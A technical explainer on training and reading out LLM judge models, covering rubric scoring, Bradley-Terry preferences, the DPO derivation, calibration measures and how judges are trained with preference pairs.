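# Training language models to score text: judge models, preference optimisation and calibration

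## What are judge models, and what does preference optimisation do?

A judge model is a language model that reads a text and gives it a numerical score for quality or safety. Developers need judge models because much of what a chatbot writes, such as medical advice, has no answer key and can't be checked by a short program. Preference optimisation is a family of training methods in which a language model learns from pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. Developers first used these methods on models that answer questions, but they can also be used to train judges.

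*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its medical training data. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is dangerously acidic, and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting that fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. Another language model used the reference answer to write a rubric, a checklist of seven weighted criteria. An answer earns 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why the correction is only partial, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's weight and blood values, and 2 for interpreting his test result. It loses a point if it leaves out the risk of overcorrection.

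Suppose a chatbot applies the formula, shows the arithmetic, uses the patient's figures and recommends 150 mEq, but gives no reason for stopping there and no warning. The judge marks each criterion yes or no, one at a time, and the answer earns 16 points and loses 1. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, here 22, which gives a score of 15/22, or 0.68. An answer that told the doctor to give all 780 mEq at once, again with no warning, might still earn the points for the formula and the patient's figures and score 7/22, or 0.32. If a third of the marks is too many for advice that could harm the patient, the rubric has to change, because the judge only applies it.

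A judge can also give the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10, instead of counting rubric items one by one, and the developer rescales that rating to run from 0 to 1. The rubric still helps with this kind of rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on ratings from a judge that saw the rubric and another on ratings from a judge that saw only the question and answer. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the first model did up to 31 per cent better in relative terms.

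### What the scores are for

The oldest use of judge models is evaluation, in which a judge scores the outputs of two systems to see which does better. For example, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses judges to label how relevant documents are to a search query, then uses the labels to compare search systems.

Another use of scores is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions, using a stronger language model to grade the selected answers. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 points with forty.

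In training, the score becomes a reward for the model being trained, which is called the policy. Gunjal and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each question and had GPT-4o-mini score them. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Filtering is a milder way to use the scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method, RS-DPO, that samples several answers per question and keeps only pairs whose score gap passes a test.

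A judge that suits one of these jobs may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that scored each criterion as true or false with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, the 0-to-10 version agreed with the majority verdict of three larger models less often than the true-or-false version did in all four settings. Yet it trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. They attribute this to finer scores producing fewer ties, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

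### One text or two

The judge in the bicarbonate case scored a single text, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model compares two texts and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging mainly with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with tasks such as grading students' work, where a score has to be meaningful without a comparison.

Pairwise judging can reveal distinctions that separate scores miss. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both formats. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two answers tied in 59.8 per cent of pairs (on the main benchmark it used only about twenty distinct values). When the prompt asked which answer was better, 3.9 per cent tied. Recovery, the share of the possible gain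 over random choice that the judge captures, rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels had a preference, the pairwise verdict agreed with those labels 78.5 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 could often distinguish answers to which it had given the same score. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because the set includes 500 easy pairs that inflate recovery and the advantage did not always hold up in stricter tests with four candidates.

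Pairwise judging takes 45 calls to compare every pair among ten answers, instead of the ten needed to score each one separately. It also only ranks the answers relative to each other, so it doesn't show whether the best one is good.

A second distinction is the kind of model that returns the number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a scalar reward model as an ordinary language model with one more layer on top, which maps the question and answer together to a single unbounded number without writing any text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers. They can also train it pointwise, by regression on human ratings, but Xiao and Zhu warn that annotators often rate similar texts differently, and a model trained to match the absolute ratings learns that inconsistency too.

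The other kind of judge writes a critique and then a verdict, and the developer needs a readout, a rule for turning the model's output into a score. The critique is attractive because a person can read it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge with only two possible verdicts often reaches the right one even when its argument is bad. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the critiques of several such judges with human ones and found that, in strong models, 20 to 30 per cent of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. In one example, the judge picks the better of two answers on the French Revolution for its structure and calls both answers factually correct. The human annotator had preferred the same answer because the other one contained historical errors.

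### From scores to preferences

Two small functions connect scores to probabilities. The sigmoid, written σ, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The sigmoid function gives 0.5 at 0, about 0.88 at 2 and about 0.12 at −2. Its inverse, the logit, maps a probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), so the logit of 0.5 is 0 and the logit of 0.88 is about 2.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the sigmoid to turn two scores into a prediction. If text A has score a and text B has score b, then

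probability that people prefer A to B = σ(a − b)

If a scalar reward model scores text A at 3.0 and text B at 1.6, the difference is 1.4, and the model predicts that people will choose A about 80 per cent of the time, because σ(1.4) ≈ 0.8, where σ is the logistic function. The developer fits these predictions to human choices by training the model to minimise −log σ(score of the chosen text − score of the rejected text).

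Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both gives 103.0 and 101.6, but the difference is still 1.4 and the prediction is still 80 per cent. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can differ for every prompt without changing any preference between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained only on such pairs therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 on one question and 1 on another does not show which answer is better. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the spread of scores is arbitrary too, because a judge may be more decisive on one query than on the next. To bring the queries in their data onto a common scale, they had to multiply the scores by factors that mostly ranged from 0.86 to 2.72.

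### The DPO loss

The older method of learning from preferences first trains a scalar reward model on human choices, then uses reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its loss can be derived from the older method in a few steps.

Start with what the reinforcement learning was meant to achieve. For a prompt x, the policy π should write outputs y with a high reward r(x,y), without straying far from a frozen reference model, ref, which is usually the policy as it stood before this training:

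maximise the average of r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) )

The average is over outputs that the policy generates. The second term, once averaged, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets its weight. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on texts like those it was trained on. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

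This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

best(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective and dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the divergence between π and best, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal policy is π = best.

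Unfortunately Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, which is hopeless to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get around it by reading the equation backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log( best(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term is now a constant that depends on the prompt and not on the output, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores exactly such constants. Subtract the reward of the rejected output from that of the chosen one, and Z(x) cancels. Put the policy in training in the place of the ideal one, and what remains is

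margin = β · [ log( π(chosen|x) / ref(chosen|x) ) − log( π(rejected|x) / ref(rejected|x) ) ]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Everything in it is a probability that the two language models can supply. A single pair shows the arithmetic, with β at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used:

| Output | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
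| Chosen | −12 | −12.5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected | −11 | −10.8 | −0.2 |

The differences are 0.7 apart, so the margin is 0.07, the predicted preference σ(0.07) is 0.517, and the loss is 0.659. Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss is now slightly lower because the policy has learned a little.

The rejected output is still more likely than the chosen one, by a factor of about 2.7 (a log-probability of −11 against −12). DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference, but the chosen output doesn't have to become the more likely of the two. With β at 0.1, the predicted preference moves much only if this shift is large. To reach 0.8, the ratio between the two probabilities must change by a factor of 4 to the tenth power, or about a million,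 compared with the reference. Over a text of several hundred words, that is a small average change per word.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−margin). Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin get little weight, and pairs that it orders wrongly get more. When Rafailov and colleagues used a plain probability ratio without this weight, the model could degenerate.

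"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023) tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for summaries from PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The comparison used a fixed set of preference pairs and a single training run, a setup that later work has mostly stopped using.

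### Training in rounds

As a policy trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, it stops writing the kind of text the pairs contain, and further training corrects mistakes it no longer makes. The remedy is to collect new pairs during training. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), the current model writes several outputs for each prompt, a rule sorts them into winners and losers, and the resulting pairs are used to train the next model. That model then writes the outputs for the next round.

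*AIPO* (2024) tested a version that also updates the reference model each round. The margin then restarts from zero, and the penalty limits how far the model can move in each round but not in total. With the same total amount of data, more rounds gave better results but also increasingly long outputs, until the length itself began to hurt the results. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues still listed response length first among the superficial features that preference-based reward models pick up.

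Later evidence gives stronger support for the benefit of training in rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beats DPO on a fixed set. In the common form it describes, a separate preference model, trained beforehand on existing pairs, picks the best and worst of the new outputs. This model classified new outputs more accurately than the reward implicit in a DPO-trained policy did. Iterative DPO takes more computation because outputs must be generated and labelled again in every round.

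The derivation doesn't depend on what kind of text the outputs are. Usually x is a user's question and y is an answer, so DPO trains a model to answer questions. But x can also be a question together with an answer and a request to grade that answer. Then y is a judgment, usually a written rationale followed by a score, and DPO trains the model to judge by using pairs of judgments in which the better one is marked as chosen. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes training a judge first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example judgments, and then with DPO. Its judge later supplied the rewards for training other models.

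Training the judge is less familiar, and it involves two numbers that are easy to confuse. The score in the judgment, say 7 out of 10, rates the answer, while DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, rates the judgment itself. A judgment that gives a poor answer 2 out of 10 should therefore get a high reward.

### Ranking well and being right

A trained judge's score of 0.8 for an answer can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the answer is good only if the judge is calibrated. This means that about 80 per cent of the answers it scores 0.8 turn out to be good.

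Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score are two measures of calibration. To compute ECE, we sort the cases into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of positives, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − z)², where p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is not. Lower values are better for both.

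The table compares three imaginary judges on ten answers, five good and five bad. The ECE uses bins 0.1 wide. The third column shows how many of the 25 pairs of one good and one bad answer the judge orders correctly, with a tie counting as half.

| Scores for the five good answers | Scores for the five bad answers | Pairs in the right order | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | 25 | 0.445 | 0.424 |
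| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.5 for all | 12.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

The judge in the top row ranks perfectly, scoring every good answer above every bad one. But its scores average 0.945 when only half the answers are good, and its Brier score is worse than that of the judge in the bottom row, which gives every answer 0.5 regardless of quality. A developer who kept every answer with a score of at least 0.9 would keep all ten, including the five bad ones.

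The bottom row also shows a weakness of the ECE, since a judge with no information gets a perfect zero. The Brier score does distinguish this judge from the useful one in the middle row. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) prioritises the Brier score and the log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the actual outcome) over the ECE when it assesses judges. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a judge gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability.

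Measures of ranking can't detect the problem in the top row, because they don't change under any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration figure for its scores and treats them only as a ranking. In the experiments of *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), correcting the judges' scales likewise left their rank correlation with human ratings unchanged at 0.494.

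How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N selection needs only the order within one prompt, as Landesberg stresses, and the top-row judge would do it flawlessly. Landesberg's example shows the opposite failure. Four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same score, so the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. If that shared score were 0.74, the judge would be right on average but useless for choosing between the candidates. Filtering by a threshold, or averaging over many different prompts, needs scores that mean the same thing on every prompt.

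Real judges show both patterns. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) takes the gap between a judge's scores for two answers, multiplies it by a fitted factor and reads the sigmoid of the result as the probability that the first answer wins. Measured against human votes, the ECE was between 0.027 and 0.058 for seven of eight judges. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. The arbitrary constant added to the scores cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but it remains in a single score. When Schmidt and colleagues put single Bradley-Terry scores through a sigmoid and compared the results with the judge's own yes-or-no answers about each document, the ECE was 0.371. Fitting an offset and a scale for each query reduced it to 0.017 without changing how the documents ranked for that query. Measured against human annotators' grades, the ECE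 after fitting was 0.054.

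## How does a model that writes text produce a continuous score?

A judge model's score can come from its internal state, its token probabilities or the text it writes. As the model reads a question, an answer and a request to grade the answer, it computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. From that state it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, part of a word or a short string of digits). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then draws its next token from those probabilities.

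### An added output layer

A scalar reward model uses the internal state. Its extra layer multiplies the state h, as it stands after the last token, by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

An added layer outputs a continuous score directly. Scoring takes one pass over the text, because the model writes nothing. But the developer must first train the layer's new weights, which takes data. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, chose a judge that outputs score tokens instead, because it needs less training data. Adding a layer also requires access to the model's internals, and the layer produces no explanation of its score.

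### Written numbers

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number and read what it writes. With greedy decoding, where the model always writes the likeliest token, the score is

score = the k with the highest p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of the token for score k. This takes one call and works with any model, including closed ones.

The weakness of having a model write its score as a number is that models use few of the numbers available to them. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, had nine models answer yes-or-no questions and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The typical model used six confidence levels on a benchmark, and a single level covered 58 per cent of the cases. Those were classification tasks, but judges that grade answers can bunch their scores too. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges rated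 solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The ratings from Qwen3-235B-A22B clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale.

A developer can get finer scores by letting the model pick its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and averaging N attempts:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested averaging with five sampled scores on a scale of 1 to 5. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average had a correlation of 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.635 for greedy decoding. The median and the most common score did only slightly better than greedy decoding. This is probably because averaging can give a score between 4 and 5 when the samples are split between them, whereas the median and the most common score are usually whole numbers.

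The drawback is that the compute required grows with the number of samples. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 calls for each solution in one of its tests.

### The expected score

Sampling only estimates an average that a developer can compute exactly if the model's probabilities are visible. The expected score weights each allowed score by its probability:

expected score = Σ k · p(k)

The sum includes only the allowed scores, whose probabilities are first divided by their total so that they add up to one. Otherwise, any probability on other tokens would lower the score.

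Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5 and puts no probability on 1 or 2:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Second answer | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.1 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4. The expected scores are 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.8 for the first answer and 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.25 = 4.1 for the second, which breaks the tie. Sampling would show this difference less reliably. With five samples per answer, the second answer's average is higher about 69 per cent of the time, equal about 15 per cent of the time and lower in the remaining cases.

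The average also minimises the expected squared error, provided the probabilities accurately reflect how likely each score is to be the true one. If we predict v, the expected squared error is Σ p(k) · (v − k)², and setting its derivative to zero gives v = Σ k · p(k). The most likely score is the best choice only if every wrong score is equally bad, so that an error of four points counts the same as an error of one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the average of the true score, given what the judge has seen, also maximises the Pearson correlation with the true scores.

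The formula still gives poor scores if the model's probabilities are poor. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) applied it to Mistral-7B before any training as a judge, and the correlation with reference ratings averaged only 0.247 over four test sets. After the model was trained on squared error, the same formula gave an average correlation of 0.623.

*ALMA* is an early example of how much the readout can matter. Human annotators rated 4,000 answers from 0 (unusable) to 10 (outstanding), and Yasunaga and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 base model on the ratings. They tested the judge on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which the better one should get the higher score. Using the weighted average over the eleven scores instead of the judge's integer raised its accuracy from 66.9 to 84.6 per cent. Further training on the judge's own scores brought it to 86.3 per cent. They then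 used the judge to pick the best of 200 answers to each prompt and trained a chatbot on the winners over ten rounds. With GPT-4o as the grader, the chatbot scored 8.22, nearly matching the 8.25 of Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct.

Part of the 17 points probably came from how the benchmark treated ties. The integer judge got 35.7 per cent on the hard chat questions, which is below chance and suggests that a tie counted as a mistake. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) later found smaller gains, using scores from 1 to 9 and giving half a point for a tie. On RewardBench, using the expected score instead of the most likely score raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent with GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. Across all the paper's judges, formats and test sets, the expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

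*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found the same overall result with newer small models. The expected score correlated better with human ratings in most runs. The paper also compared five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. Each scale was the best in at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset, so a developer has to test the scale as well as the readout.

p(k) can be fiddly to obtain. Some models write a number such as 23 as two tokens, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the number's probability by multiplying the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" given "2". A "2" counts as the number 2 only if the text ends there. On a scale of 0 to 10, a readout that used only the first digit would count a 10 as a 1. Another problem is that companies return the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank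 but Cannot Score* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of its judges, got the top 20 tokens and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score not among them.

### Yes against no

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is correct. The score is then the probability of "yes" as a share of the two:

p = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no))

*ReGround* (2026) uses this formula, with the letters A and B as the two verdicts, to rank passages of a paper by how well they address a reviewer's comment. Here ℓ is the log-probability of each token. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(ℓ_yes) gives

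p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no))) = σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no)

The score is the sigmoid of the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The Bradley-Terry model has the same form but uses the difference between the scores of two texts. Raw logits give the same result as log-probabilities because they differ from them by the same constant for every token, which cancels in the subtraction. If "yes" has a log-probability of −0.6 and "no" has −2.0, their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.14, and other tokens share the remaining 0.32. The difference is 1.4 and the score is σ(1.4), or 0.80.

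This is the expected score on a scale where yes is 1 and no is 0. It takes one call and one token. A model can write the same verdict in several ways, such as "yes" or "Yes", so *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict. It also rejects the written verdict as a baseline, because a bare yes or no keeps only one bit of the distribution and produces many ties.

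The weakness of this readout is that its probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues could test it on two models, and the model's confidence in its verdict was above 0.99 in 65 to 94 per cent of cases. When confidence is that high, differences between answers appear only in the third or fourth decimal place. The question is also narrower, because a judge asked only whether an answer is acceptable should give a score near 1 to any answer that almost certainly is, even if it is not excellent.

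### The reward implicit in a DPO-trained model

DPO provides a readout that needs neither a score token nor an added layer. For a question x and an answer y, the implicit reward is

reward = β · log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) )

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the developer runs the answer through both the trained model and the reference, adds up the token log-probabilities from each, and subtracts the reference's total from the trained model's. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen output gets a reward of 0.05 and the rejected one −0.02. Neither model has to generate text, but both have to be available and process the whole answer.

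Because the formula leaves out the term β · log Z(x), the implicit reward can only be used to rank answers to the same question. In a judge trained with DPO, the implicit reward measures the quality of the judgment, not of the answer being judged, so the developer still needs one of the other readouts to score the answer.

### What a rationale does to the score

Many judges write a rationale before the score. The developer can still read the probabilities where the score appears, but by then the rationale has often determined the score. Wang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the score distribution with and without a rationale. The table gives their RewardBench results for judges that score one answer at a time, with the standard deviation converted to points on the 1-to-9 scale.

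| Judge | Rationale first? | Average spread | Accuracy, likeliest score | Accuracy, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.31 | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.82 | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.48 | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.81 | 72.2% | 79.3% |

A spread of 0.31 is about what a judge would have if it put 90 per cent of the probability on one score and 10 per cent on the next. The score is still slightly uncertain, but it has lost most of its gradation. For Llama-3.1-8B, using the expected score instead of the most likely one gains 7.1 points without a rationale but only 3.1 points with one.

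The reason is that much of the uncertainty is about which rationale the model will write. If c stands for a rationale, the full probability of score k is

p(k) = Σ p(c) · p(k given c)

where the sum runs over every rationale the model might write. A readout taken after one rationale sees only p(k given c) for that c. Suppose half of the possible rationales notice an error and end in a 3, while the other half miss it and end in a 5. The expected score over all rationales is 4, but any single reading gives almost exactly 3 or almost exactly 5. To recover the 4, the developer has to sample several rationales and average the results, which brings back the cost of repeated sampling. Yasunaga and colleagues left rationales out of *ALMA* partly for this reason, and because a version with rationales did about equally well.

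A judge that leaves out the rationale uses fewer tokens and is sometimes more accurate. When *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) asked its judge for the score before the explanation, agreement with human annotators rose and the number of tokens per judgment fell from about 150 to 10.

Other results favour rationales. Yamauchi and colleagues found that a rationale raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings from 0.422 to 0.487 when it had neither a reference answer nor a description of each score, but made almost no difference when it had both. Wang and colleagues found that small judges often did much worse without a rationale when they had to pick the better of two answers. Chiang and colleagues trained a judge to write rationales and to make the expected score after them accurate, and it reached a correlation of 0.650, compared with 0.623 for the judge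 trained without rationales. The narrowing is therefore a good reason to test an untrained judge without a rationale, especially when it scores one answer at a time, but it doesn't justify ruling out rationales altogether.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Many closed models now return few token probabilities or none. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists which models return them. GPT-4o returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return only five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models never had it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) needed a judge that exposed its probabilities, wrote each score as a single token and could work without a reasoning mode, and found that GPT-6 Astra rejected such requests. Five tokens can be too few, because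 on a scale of 0 to 9 the probabilities of at least half the scores are missing.

For these models, that leaves written numbers and repeated sampling. Written numbers may be a better option than they used to be. Hsiao compared written confidence with a probability-weighted rating on summaries that experts had graded. The written-confidence prompt asked for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, warned models that they had been overconfident, and had them argue for both verdicts before choosing. With the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the weighted rating held up better on the more subjective criteria, but with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the written confidence did. The comparison covers only four models, and the two prompts asked for different things, so how the score was obtained may not explain the whole difference.

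Hsiao also found that free-form reasoning made models use slightly less of the 0-to-100 range, while arguing both sides did not. This narrows the spread of scores across many answers, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a narrowing of the uncertainty about one answer.

### Do the decimals mean anything?

A decimal score such as 3.8 is more useful than a whole number only if the decimal separates answers that really differ. Dividing a rating by 5 doesn't do this, because answers that tied at 4 now tie at 0.8. Asking the model for more digits can make its scores worse. When Sun and colleagues asked for confidences with three decimals, the ranking of cases got worse in all six combinations of model and benchmark they tried. In one combination, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, fell from 0.936 to 0.580, which is worse than random scores would get.

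The decimals in an expected score come from probabilities that the model computed, so they may be informative. Wang and colleagues tested this on judges that wrote no rationale, by taking the pairs where the most likely scores tied and measuring how often the expected score favoured the better answer. GPT-4o tied on 17 per cent of the RewardBench pairs, and the expected score was right on 72 per cent of those. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35 per cent, and the expected score was right on 69 per cent of those. Random guessing would be right on 50 per cent, so the decimals did carry information.

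The decimals add little information on a finer scale. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a scale of 1 to 99 and rounded GPT-4o's expected scores to whole numbers. Only 3 per cent of the pairs still tied, and in those the answer with the higher unrounded score was the better one 53 per cent of the time. There were fewer than about a hundred such pairs, so this result is indistinguishable from chance.

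An expected score also hides how widely the judge's probabilities are spread. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) represents a true rating of 3.7 as a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. But a judge that puts 0.325 on 1 and 0.675 on 5 has the same expected score. In the first case the answer is fairly good, and in the second it is either excellent or terrible. A developer who wants to filter out dangerous medical advice should treat the two differently. One remedy is to lower each score according to how far the distribution extends below its average. When Wang and colleagues tried a version of this on RewardBench, accuracy rose from 88.0 to 88.4 per cent with GPT-4o and from 79.3 to 79.9 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B.

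## How does preference optimisation teach a judge to score?

A readout can only pass on the probabilities that a judge already has. To get better scores, a developer has to change the judge itself, and preference optimisation does this by training it on pairs of judgments. Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues gave the clearest recipe in an early paper, *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (October 2024). They had an 8-billion-parameter judge write ten judgments of each answer, used labelled scores to sort the good judgments from the bad, trained the judge on the resulting pairs with DPO, and then repeated the cycle.

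### The starting judge

Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score single answers and another to pick the better of two, then merged the weights of the two copies into one judge. To score an answer, the judge reads the conversation and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, then writes a rationale followed by a score.

The single-answer examples came from the Feedback Collection, a dataset that Kim, Shin and colleagues built for *Prometheus* (2023), an earlier judge model. It contains 100,000 answers, 20,000 for each score from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 wrote all of them. For every question, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one answer that would earn each score, with matching feedback. An answer's label is therefore the score they requested. No human rated the answers, and if GPT-4 was asked for a 2 but wrote something that deserved a 3, the label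 is still 2.

### Building pairs from labelled scores

For each answer, the judge writes ten judgments at temperature 1, sampling each token in proportion to its probability. The judgments differ in their rationales, and many differ in their scores. A preference pair can use any judgment whose score matches the label as the chosen response and any other judgment as the rejected one.

Suppose the label is 4 and the ten scores are 4, 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Four match the label and six don't, so pairing every match with every miss gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A developer can set a minimum margin, the smallest gap allowed between the chosen score and the rejected one. This gap is in rating points, unlike the margin in the DPO loss, which comes from log-probabilities. With a minimum of 2, only the judgments with a score of 2 or 1 can be rejected, which leaves 4 × 2 = 8 pairs.

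The rule determines which answers the judge learns from. An answer contributes nothing to training if all ten scores match the label or if none do, because a pair needs one score to choose and one to reject. With a minimum margin of 1, an answer produces 22.5 pairs on average if the judge matches the label half the time, and 8.1 if it matches nine times in ten. Training therefore concentrates on answers that the judge scores inconsistently.

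A minimum margin of 2 also limits which errors the pairs can correct. When the label is 4, a judgment that gave a 5 is only one point off, so it never appears as a rejected judgment. The pairs for that answer can therefore only teach the judge not to score it too low. When the label is 2, the pairs can only teach the judge not to score the answer too high.

### What one pair changes

Suppose the medical answer that recommended 150 mEq of bicarbonate but left out the warning about overcorrection has a label of 4. The chosen judgment describes the dose as appropriate, points out the missing warning and gives a score of 4. The rejected judgment treats 150 as a mistake, because the formula gives 780, and gives a score of 2.

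DPO works with the log-probability of the whole judgment, which has two parts:

log π(judgment | x) = log π(rationale | x) + log π(score | x, rationale)

Here x is everything the judge reads. A training step pushes up the probability of each token in the chosen judgment and pushes down the probability of each token in the rejected one, all with the same weight, w = β · σ(−margin). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair starts with a margin of 0, so σ(−margin) starts at 1/2. If β is 0.1, w starts at 0.05.

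The push on a particular token also depends on how sure the judge already was of it. If the judge gave the token a probability of p, the push on its logit is

w · (1 − p)

upwards in the chosen judgment and downwards in the rejected one. By the time the judge has written that 150 is a slip, it is almost bound to give a low score. If the 2 has a probability of 0.98 at that point, the push on it is only 0.02w. Earlier in the rationale, the judge could still have gone either way, and the word that began the false accusation might have had a probability of 0.3. The push on that word is 0.7w, or 35 times as large. So the pair mainly teaches the judge to write a different rationale, and the score changes because the rationale does.

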